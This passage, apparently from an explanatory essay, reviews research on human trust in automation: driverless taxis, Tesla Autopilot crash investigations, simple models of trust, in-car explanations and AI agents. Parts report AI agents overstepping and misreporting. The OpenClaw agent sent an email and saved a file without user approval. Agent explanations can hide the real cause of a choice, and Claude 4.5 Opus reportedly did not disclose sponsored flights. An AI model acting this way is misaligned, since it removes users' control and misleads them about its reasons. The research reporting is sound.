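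These two results can be partly reconciled. News of incidents reaches people all over the country, while expansion into new cities gives more people a practical reason to consider a ride. Someone may think less of the company than before and still want a taxi home, which is another example of reliance and trust changing separately. The freeway ban cannot explain the worse impression, because it did not come until November. The investigation into a child's injury and a recall over flooded roads came earlier in the year and may have contributed.

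### Riders and everyone else

Only 5% of the Los Angeles residents had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Public opinion of driverless taxis therefore comes mostly from people who have not recently ridden in one.

Riders might well trust driverless taxis more than other people do, but a survey that found this would not show that riding had caused it, because people who already trust the taxis are more likely to try them. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 trust the taxis, and a fifth of them take a ride, compared with one in 80 of the others. Of the 50 riders, 40 will have trusted the taxis beforehand. Even if the rides changed nobody's mind, a survey would then find that 80% of riders trust the taxis, compared with 17% of everyone else.

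Riders in Los Angeles also tended to be younger than other residents and were more likely to have university degrees. The survey included too few riders to support firm conclusions about them, since 5% of 1,280 is 64 people, and any percentage for a group that size could be wrong by about 12 points in either direction. Better evidence would come from asking the same people before and after their first ride, or from giving free rides to people chosen at random.

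### Why people want much more than average safety

A self-driving car that crashed slightly less often than the average driver would prevent some injuries. But Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found, in three experiments and surveys with 4,566 participants, that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. They identified two psychological causes of this reluctance.

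People tend to think they drive better than average, as Slotkin also argued. If a woman believes she crashes half as often as the average driver, riding in a car that crashes 20% less often than average will seem to her 60% more dangerous than driving herself. People also show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Shariff and his co-authors found both tendencies hard to overcome, and suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

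But some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that drunk driving was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Since drunk drivers probably account for a small share of all miles, a sober driver's risk of a fatal crash may be up to about 40% below the average. Someone who never drives drunk is right to want a car that is safer than the average driver before letting it drive.

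Waymo's record meets that higher standard, at least for injuries on city streets. By Waymo's benchmark, a driver who crashes half as often as average would still have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the taxis' rate. Such a driver's own skill is therefore not a good reason to refuse a ride.

People's confidence in their own driving is also less relevant to taxis, since the passenger wouldn't be driving in either case. Yet when YouGov asked 1,002 American adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% chose the human driver. Of 1,000 British adults YouGov asked, 85% did. Algorithm aversion could explain part of this preference. So could a tendency to hold machines to a higher standard, as Franklin and colleagues' participants seemed to do when they blamed machines more than people for the same crash.

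### Reasons that have nothing to do with crashes

Some people would choose a human driver even if they knew a driverless taxi was safer. According to Jervis, Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses. Better crash statistics would not reduce that fear and might increase it, because safer taxis are more likely to replace drivers. A person who refuses a ride for this reason may have an accurate opinion of the car's driving, so it would be a mistake to count the refusal as undertrust.

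Weather directly affects safety. In the American YouGov poll, 29% said they would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, while 53% rejected the taxis under all circumstances. Waymo's published record includes little driving in snow, so the 29% took a more careful position than people who would trust the taxis everywhere or never.

Personal safety is another legitimate reason, and it can favour driverless taxis. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers. This gives some support to the premise of Waymo's advertising that women will feel safer without a driver, although most women did not rate either service as safe. A woman could reasonably prefer a driverless taxi late at night even if she thought it more likely to crash than an Uber.

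## Whether using a system teaches people how far to trust it

Most people who distrust driverless taxis have not recently ridden in one. Someone who uses a machine every day has better evidence, which could correct both too little trust and too much. But nearly all of that evidence comes from days when nothing went wrong, so it is little help in judging a machine that fails rarely but badly.

### A simple model of learning from use

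Suppose a driver's trust T is the chance, in the driver's opinion, that the car will get through the next trip without a serious mistake. The following rule for updating it is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

- After a good trip, trust closes 5% of its gap to 1, so T becomes T + 0.05 × (1 − T).
- After a failure, trust loses 30% of its value, so T becomes 0.7 × T.

A driver's trust that starts at 0.5 rises to about 0.98 after 60 good trips. One failure then lowers it to about 0.68, and it takes about 36 more good trips to get back to 0.95.

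A driver who reacts this strongly to failure is unlikely to overtrust a car that fails often, but can overtrust one that rarely fails. If the car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 20, the driver's trust averages 0.76 over the long run, although the car does well on 95% of trips. If it makes a serious mistake on only one trip in 5,000, the driver's trust passes the correct figure of 0.9998 after 153 good trips and keeps rising until the car fails. After a failure, trust takes about 143 trips to pass the correct figure again. The driver then overtrusts the car until the next failure, which is thousands of trips away on average.

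With the costs assumed earlier ($1 million for a serious error and $5 for the effort of watching), a driver should watch the road unless such errors happen on fewer than one trip in 200,000. The driver in the model comes to believe that the car is this good after 225 good trips, which takes less than four months at two trips a day. About 96% of drivers would get that far without seeing a failure, and would then stop watching a car whose unwatched mistakes cost an average of $200 a trip.

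A driver who reasoned statistically would keep watching the car even after 225 trips without an error. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the error rate is probably below one in 75 trips. Showing that it is probably below one in 200,000 would take 600,000 error-free trips, which a fleet can record but an individual owner cannot. Personal experience can therefore show an owner that a car is unreliable, but not that it is safe to leave unwatched.

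### How trust changes in experiments

Not everyone loses trust faster than they gain it. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also reported whether their trust had risen or fallen. The researchers fitted equations to each person's reports, with separate terms for periods when the robots did better or worse than expected from their earlier results.

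Only 32.6% of participants belonged to a "pessimistic" group that was quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. Another 59.2% were "ambivalent", with trust that rose and fell at similar speeds, and 8.2%, apparently four people, gained trust faster than they lost it. Even for the ambivalent group, the fitted equation weights poor performance about 2.7 times as heavily as equally good performance. In the equation for the pessimistic group, worse performance slightly raises trust, so those participants may have been reacting to something other than the search rate. The robots' worst fault was also slowness, which is much less serious than a car steering towards a lorry.

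When a failure does no harm, trust can recover much faster than in the model. In a German driving-simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a car drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. In the group whose drive went smoothly, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7. In the other group, the car malfunctioned halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust in that group fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre.

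The car also sometimes reached a design limit and asked the participant to take over. The first request lowered trust only briefly. After a second request, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered by the last measurement, which came soon afterwards.

In a second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants in advance that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice. They did not start with significantly less trust than the others. When the car malfunctioned during the main drive, their trust fell by 0.08 points, compared with 0.47 for people who had not received this information.

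These two groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested each group's fall separately without testing whether one fall was larger than the other. The benefit is therefore plausible but not well established. If the benefit is real, people were reacting partly to the surprise, as Viehoff's account of broken trust would predict.

Some people follow a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 people followed the robot when it offered to show the way out. In a small follow-up test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

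This is strong evidence that people relied on the robot but weaker evidence that they trusted it. A frightened person in a smoky corridor may follow the only guide available without having much confidence in it. Also, for all the participants knew, a robot that got lost on the way to a meeting could still have an accurate map of the fire exits. But if people depend on a machine most when they have no time to think about it, having seen it make mistakes may not protect them.

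### Drivers who stopped watching

Tesla's Autopilot has been a large-scale test of supervised automation. It keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must still watch the road. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation that covered about 2 million Teslas.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Investigators set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, the investigators could estimate how long before the impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

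| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers 440 feet in five seconds, which gave many of these drivers plenty of room to brake. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

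The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, so the company's monitoring had failed to detect whether they were watching the road.

Autopilot may also have taught drivers to leave the steering alone. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, the system resisted and then switched off its steering assistance, so the driver had to turn it back on after each correction. NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' systems, which paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Some Tesla drivers apparently did not notice that the steering assistance was off. In 111 of the crashes, the driver seemed to have switched it off by accident while the cruise control kept running.

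These figures are good evidence that inattention contributed to many crashes, but they do not show how often drivers were inattentive. Attentive drivers avoid most hazards and so rarely appear in crash reports. If one driver in 20 looked away and hit every hazard, while attentive drivers avoided 95% of them, inattentive drivers would account for about half of all crashes. NHTSA also could not establish how often cars using Autopilot crashed, because Tesla did not learn of every crash.

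The investigators also did not report how long the drivers had been using Autopilot. The model predicts this inattention after months of good trips, but some drivers may have overtrusted the system from the first day.

### The recall and the verdict

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and offered an update with more effective warnings. NHTSA (2024) concluded that Autopilot had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. When it closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had fixed the problem, and listed 20 crashes in the opening document.

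Warnings could make supervised driving safer without correcting how much drivers trust the car. The car's failures are too rare to keep a driver alert, but an alarm can sound every time the driver looks away. A driver who thinks the car never makes mistakes may still look back at the road to stop the noise.

A jury considered how to divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while his Autopilot-equipped Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside a parked SUV.

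Claims Journal (2026) reports that the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The verdict against the company was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

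A manufacturer that can predict that many drivers will stop paying attention can design for it, even if each of those drivers is also at fault. The driver's greater share of responsibility therefore does not fully rebut the verdict. It is less clear whether failing to design for inattention deserves punitive damages.

### What to call the system

NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to overestimate the system. Other manufacturers mostly used words such as "assist" or "team". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and unlawful descriptions of Tesla's driver-assistance features.

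Tesla avoided a suspension of its licences by changing its marketing. Electrek (2026) reports that the company stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and clarified in the name "Full Self-Driving" that the driver must supervise. The change also steered customers towards Full Self-Driving, for which Tesla was introducing a $99 monthly subscription.

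In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after German objections to the old name. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes this as an attempt to help win approval there. Tesla still uses the old name in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

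A more modest name should reduce overtrust among new owners, but experience may soon outweigh the name's effect. In the model, a driver whose trust starts at 0.9 because of an impressive name stops watching after 194 good trips. A driver who starts at 0.5 stops after 225, only about two weeks later at two trips a day. The effect could last longer if the name also changed how drivers interpret events. Someone who thinks of the system as an assistant may see a sudden swerve as a reason to pay attention, while someone who thinks the car drives itself may dismiss it as a glitch.

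Federal regulators are also examining Full Self-Driving. In March 2026, Electrek counted three investigations. The first concerned crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The second covered 58 incidents involving traffic violations such as running red lights, and the third concerned how Tesla reports crashes. By July, the visibility investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek.

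Improving a supervised system may make people less attentive while it still needs supervision. If an update cuts serious mistakes from one trip in 500 to one in 5,000, a driver who keeps watching is safer. But the chance of getting through 225 trips without a serious mistake rises from about 64% to 96%, so more drivers will conclude that they can look away.

### Blame for the human supervisor

A driver who trusts a supervised car too much also risks taking the blame when it crashes. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people each read one of five stories about a car that had been driving itself successfully for a long time. The car then met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

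In one story, the driver was paying full attention. In the others, the driver was distracted for a shorter or longer time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or because their mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to avoid the crash, and then how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were, each on a 100-point scale.

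Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness, and associated lower awareness with less ability to avoid the crash. But they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and did not blame drivers less for being less able to respond. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. In the statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the vehicle than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

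Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because anyone's attention drifts during long periods of supervision and drivers' responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car. This argument is convincing for drivers whose minds wander, but weaker for a driver who chose to read the news, since people can be responsible for making themselves unable to act, as drunk drivers are.

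The same people might judge a driverless car differently. Studies that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people shift responsibility towards the vehicle or its maker when the person inside cannot override it. People therefore seem to blame whoever sits behind a steering wheel, even when that person has little chance of using it in time. This benefits manufacturers of supervised cars, because the public holds drivers to a duty to supervise that is hard to keep when the car usually drives well.

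### Learning to work with an AI agent

Users of AI agents also have to decide how closely to watch them, but can often set different rules for different actions. In the *Assistant or Actor?* experiment, 20 computer science students spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. All knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent like this one. They gave it five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated it from 1 to 5 after each task.

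| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internship offers or the assignment, and were much keener for it to ask first. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 students mentioned this as a risk. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

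The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users accept that an agent did a task competently but regret that it acted without their approval. Eight students were similarly surprised when the agent saved the schedule as a file without telling them. An error rate would not reflect this complaint, as supporters of the aims view would expect. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the agent showed ability but gave the students a reason to doubt its integrity.

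The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from a worse email. The researchers suggest that the email being irreversible and visible to someone else mattered more than the stakes, since the students were relaxed about the higher-stakes assignment check. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The experiment shows that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action, but it cannot show which feature of the email made them want to approve it.

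The students apparently did the tasks in the order shown, and their trust was back to 3.95 on the task after the email. They seem to have judged each kind of action separately, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity. A model with a single level of trust would have predicted some lasting damage.

One session cannot reveal what people do after months of use. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published relevant data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

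Both changes could come from a new way of supervising, although the first looks like growing trust and the second like growing doubt. People who approve each step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they seldom need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The experienced users may also have learned which mistakes to look for.

The figures do not prove that experience caused either change. People who dislike an agent tend to stop using it, so those with hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The interruption rate also does not measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. If an agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, a user who interrupts nine of those 10 catches most of the errors and a user who interrupts nine of the other 90 catches none, but both have an interruption rate of 9%.

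An experienced user who lets an agent run is in a similar position to a driver using Autopilot, because both have to notice a rare mistake in time. Unlike the driver, a programmer can often undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted line of code from an earlier version. But some actions, such as sending an email to a professor, can't be undone.

The OpenClaw researchers therefore recommend separate permissions for separate actions. A user could let the agent search files freely, have it ask once before writing to them, and require approval for every email. This would keep the user's attention on the few actions where a mistake is hardest to reverse. But they warn that if the settings become too complicated, people may allow or forbid everything.

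## Whether explanations help people trust the right amount

Someone who approves every email an agent writes still has to judge whether each email is right. They can learn from experience roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but not whether it is making one now. An explanation might help by giving them evidence about a single action.

### Four kinds of explanation

A driverless taxi could give its passenger four different kinds of explanation:

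- what it is doing ("Braking")
- why it is doing it ("Pedestrian ahead")
- how sure it is ("Possible pedestrian ahead")
- what it cannot do ("Sensors work less well in heavy snow")

Passengers can usually feel a car brake, so they learn little about the chance of an error from hearing "Braking". Such messages are more useful before the car acts. If a passenger hears "Turning left" when their destination is on the right, they can notice the possible mistake in time to object.

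When a system explains an action, people can compare its interpretation of the situation with their own. If a car's stated reason for braking is a pedestrian but the road is empty, its detection may be faulty. Such explanations, which Lee and See called process information, can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash.

A machine's statement of confidence is most directly useful for deciding when to check its work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, gets 10 wrong and marks 50 as uncertain, and eight of the 10 errors are among those 50. The chance of an error is then 16% for a marked booking and about one in 475 for an unmarked one. At the costs assumed earlier ($1,000 for a wrong booking and $5 for a check), the user should check only the marked bookings. The checks cost $250 and the two missed errors cost $2,000, for a total of $2,250, compared with $5,000 for checking everything and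 $10,000 for checking nothing. If the marks were unrelated to the errors, the same 50 checks would catch only about one error in 20, and the total cost would be about $9,750.

A statement of limits gives similar information in advance about a whole class of situations. For example, the German researchers warned drivers that large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors. Such a warning helps only if the driver recognizes the situation when it comes.

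### The calibration test

A good explanation raises trust when the system is right and lowers it when the system is wrong. Average trust cannot show whether an explanation does this.

Suppose researchers test two explanations, A and B, on the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. They count a recommendation as trusted if the user accepts it without checking. These are the invented results for explanation A:

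| Explanation A | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User trusts it | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| User checks it | 8 | 16 | 24 |

And these are the results for explanation B:

| Explanation B | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User trusts it | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| User checks it | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Users accept 76% of the recommendations with either explanation, so a study that reported only the average would find no difference. But they accept four of the 20 mistaken recommendations with explanation A and all 20 with explanation B.

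The difference can be expressed as a single number, D, which is the share of right recommendations that people trust minus the share of wrong ones that they trust. For explanation A, D is 90% − 20%, or 70 percentage points. For explanation B, it is 70% − 100%, or −30 points. An explanation that raises average trust but leaves D unchanged has made people more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. (Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss measures the same kind of failure.)

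Researchers can calculate D only if the system is sometimes wrong. In many driving experiments, it never is.

### Explaining a car that makes no mistakes

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on cars that explain their actions aloud. In it, 64 students drove a simulator for about half an hour along a 12-kilometre course. The car braked automatically for hazards in the road, such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

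Students who heard why the car was braking, whether or not they also heard that it was braking, rated it higher for intelligence, helpfulness, dominance and reliability (24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40). Those who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average. Koo and colleagues suspect that this message made the students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Students who heard both messages drove best, averaging 1.1 such errors, but felt more anxious, perhaps because they had more to take in.

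The message "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference to road-edge errors compared with silence. Of six measures of safe driving, the messages had a significant effect only on road-edge errors, so that effect may have been partly due to chance. Because the car braked only for real hazards, the experiment could not show whether a reason would have helped students notice a mistake by the car.

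The timing of an explanation may matter as well. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only when an autonomous car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Report Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. Advance explanations at least give people a chance to disagree, though higher trust alone does not show that they used that chance well.

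*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared spoken and written explanations. In the study, 36 people took three drives in a virtual-reality car. The first drive had no explanations or controls. On the second, passengers could influence the car with two buttons, "Inform" and "Intervene". The third added explanations of what the car was doing and why, which half of the participants heard and half read.

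After the third drive, trust was 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who heard the explanations than among those given text. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.88, so the true difference could easily be zero or favour text. People who heard the explanations also pressed the buttons about once more on average, but neither difference was significant.

According to the thesis, the buttons increased trust among the 17 people who liked them. Their trust averaged 5.03, compared with 4.35 for the other 19 (p = 0.047). But everyone had the buttons on that drive, so this compares people who liked them with people who didn't, and those who already trusted the car may have liked everything about it more. One participant wrote that being able to intervene "gave me peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". Thirty-two of the 36 found the third drive the most comfortable,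 though by then they had also had two drives to get used to the simulator. Twelve preferred the car with no buttons or explanations to the car with buttons alone.

Avgousti designed the car to handle every situation by itself and was interested in unnecessary interventions. More trust is always better in such a car, but it could be dangerous in one that needed its passenger to intervene.

### When the explanation is wrong

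Two other experiments gave people wrong information. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023), 30 people used a simulated Level 3 car that sometimes asked them to take over, for example because of fog or roadworks. On the first drive, a small humanoid robot explained what was happening and why. On the second, a different robot said only what was happening, and added more if the driver asked. Half of the drivers got only accurate information from the robots, while the other half got information that was wrong one time in three.

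When the robot explained everything, drivers complied with requests to take over about equally often whether its information was accurate or not. When it gave explanations only on demand, drivers who had received inaccurate information complied less often (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues concluded that full explanations had kept people trusting an unreliable robot.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Drivers refused only nine of the experiment's roughly 240 requests to take over, so the result depends on very few decisions. The on-demand robot always came second, when drivers had already heard one robot make mistakes. The requests also seem to have been genuine, so refusing to take over in fog because the robot got a detail wrong suggests too little trust. Drivers' trust ratings did not differ significantly by accuracy or by type of robot.

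Drivers took 2.45 seconds to take control after inaccurate information, compared with 1.54 seconds after accurate information. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 80 feet in the extra 0.91 seconds. The on-demand design also depends on people asking for reasons, and nine of the 30 never did.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest results on wrong explanations. Its 232 participants each watched short simulated drives, such as a car braking for a pedestrian, in three versions. The car drove correctly and identically in all three, but its explanations differed. In one version, it correctly explained, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, it gave the wrong reason by calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it gave a wrong reason and also announced the wrong action, saying "Merging right" while it was slowing down.

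| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

When the car announced the wrong action, confidence in its driving fell by roughly another half point if that action would have caused a crash.

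Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations made people think less of the driving itself. This reaction may have been reasonable, even though it was too harsh a judgment of what the car did, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 1% chance that the car's detection system is faulty. A faulty system misdescribes 20% of obstacles and a sound one misdescribes 1%. After one wrong description, the passenger should raise that estimate to about 17%.

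The calculation changes if the voice belongs to a separate assistant that only guesses at the car's reasons, as Hardin fears. Its mistakes would then be equally common whether or not the detection system was faulty, so a wrong explanation would leave the chance of a fault at 1%. Passengers therefore need to know where an explanation comes from to judge what a wrong one means.

The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show whether correct explanations increased trust. Participants watched the road and saw each drive three times, which made the errors easy to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A passenger looking at a phone might do the same.

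### Explanations that come with advice

Studies of AI advice often include wrong advice, so they can test calibration better than most driving studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between set options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help. But they did only slightly better than people who received the advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants.

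Decisions improved only slightly, so explanations probably did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Even that small improvement may be overstated, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Haag also compared explanations that list the most influential factors, show similar cases, or describe what change would have produced a different answer, and found no significant difference between them.

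A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations of individual predictions made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, but increased it among people who do. One possible reason is that people who enjoy thinking hard can find reasons to accept a bad explanation.

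Explanations can also lower trust. Irlenbusch describes an experiment on classifying film reviews in which highlighting the program's key words or showing its confidence could make people trust it less if its logic seemed strange to them. A program can be right for reasons that look odd to a person, and people who distrust it for those reasons will reject good advice. Their distrust is useful only if strange logic tends to go with wrong answers.

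Citations have a similar problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. It reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer. A citation is most useful to people who open it, because it looks much the same whether or not the source supports the answer.

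Feedback on results may calibrate trust better than explanations do. Irlenbusch describes research in which managers became more willing to use a hiring algorithm after feedback on their own mistakes, but not after an explanation of how it weighs applicants' characteristics. This feedback requires someone to know the right answer afterwards, which is easier for a forecast than for a choice of holiday.

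### Saying how sure the system is

Telling people that a system is uncertain does not automatically help them either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and led them to accept fewer answers, but did not make people more accurate. For example, if acceptance falls from 90% to 80% for right answers and from 60% to 50% for wrong ones, D stays at 30 points.

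People also need a better alternative to following the advice. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the same paper, information about the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, partly because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A traveller who learns that an AI agent has low confidence in its answer about a visa rule benefits only if they can look the rule up.

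Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had more success by changing the wording of each explanation to match the language model's internal confidence in that answer. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

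This probably explains why only some hedges work. A warning can help people decide which answers to check when it appears mostly on wrong ones, but not when it appears under every answer. This requires the model's internal confidence to predict its errors well.

How a system shows uncertainty also matters. A travel agent program could give one confidence rating for a whole itinerary or mark only the connecting flight as doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that people checked a language model's output differently depending on how finely it marked its uncertainty. More marking isn't necessarily better. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues by Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues titled *More is not better*, with a subtitle that refers to "the fragility of trust calibration".

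*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice on two tasks. Only a disclaimer about relying on the model improved appropriate reliance, and only on questions from the law school admission test. Leaving the answer implicit made people rely more on themselves, but they took much longer. Highlighting uncertainty affected reliance least and gave people a worse impression of the advice.

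### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model's explanation may also fail to describe what led to the action. The model writes explanations the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. If an agent chose a hotel because the hotel pays the agent's maker, it could still write "It's close to the station", which may be true but isn't the reason for the choice.

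Researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it does not reflect the process that produced the answer or action. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and announces a cyclist, the explanation accurately reflects its mistake, and a passenger can learn from it. If a payment influenced an agent's choice but the agent mentions only the station, its explanation is true but unfaithful, because the user doesn't find out about the payment. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' tests with sponsored flights, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship to customers.

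Auditors can look for a hidden cause of an agent's choice by changing the suspected cause and running the same request again. Suppose an agent picks a hotel in 80 of 100 trials when the hotel pays a commission, and in 30 of 100 when it doesn't. If the agent says each time that it chose the hotel for its location, its explanations omit the commission, which changed half of the outcomes. A traveller with one trip to book cannot run these trials.

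Unfaithful explanations hurt calibration because a model may be able to justify a bad choice as convincingly as a good one. Reading those reasons could raise trust in both choices equally, leaving D unchanged. By Jacovi and Miller's definition, the extra trust would be unwarranted, since the agent's choices could get worse without its reasons becoming less convincing. Readers may miss even obvious problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with more than half of the self-contradictory answers.

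These explanations can still be useful as lists of claims to check. If the agent writes that the hotel is 300 metres from the station and allows free cancellation until Friday, the traveller can confirm both without knowing why the agent chose that hotel. A log kept by ordinary software is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account. The log could show which sites the agent visited and which hotels it never looked at, but not why.

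### Explaining in the first person

"I am braking because I can see a pedestrian" gives the same practical information as "Braking: pedestrian ahead", but it presents the car as something that sees and decides. If this makes the car seem more like an agent, it could change people's trust without giving them any new information about how it drives. Wallbridge and colleagues' interim results for the car called Avia, the most direct evidence from driving, showed no significant effect of this kind.

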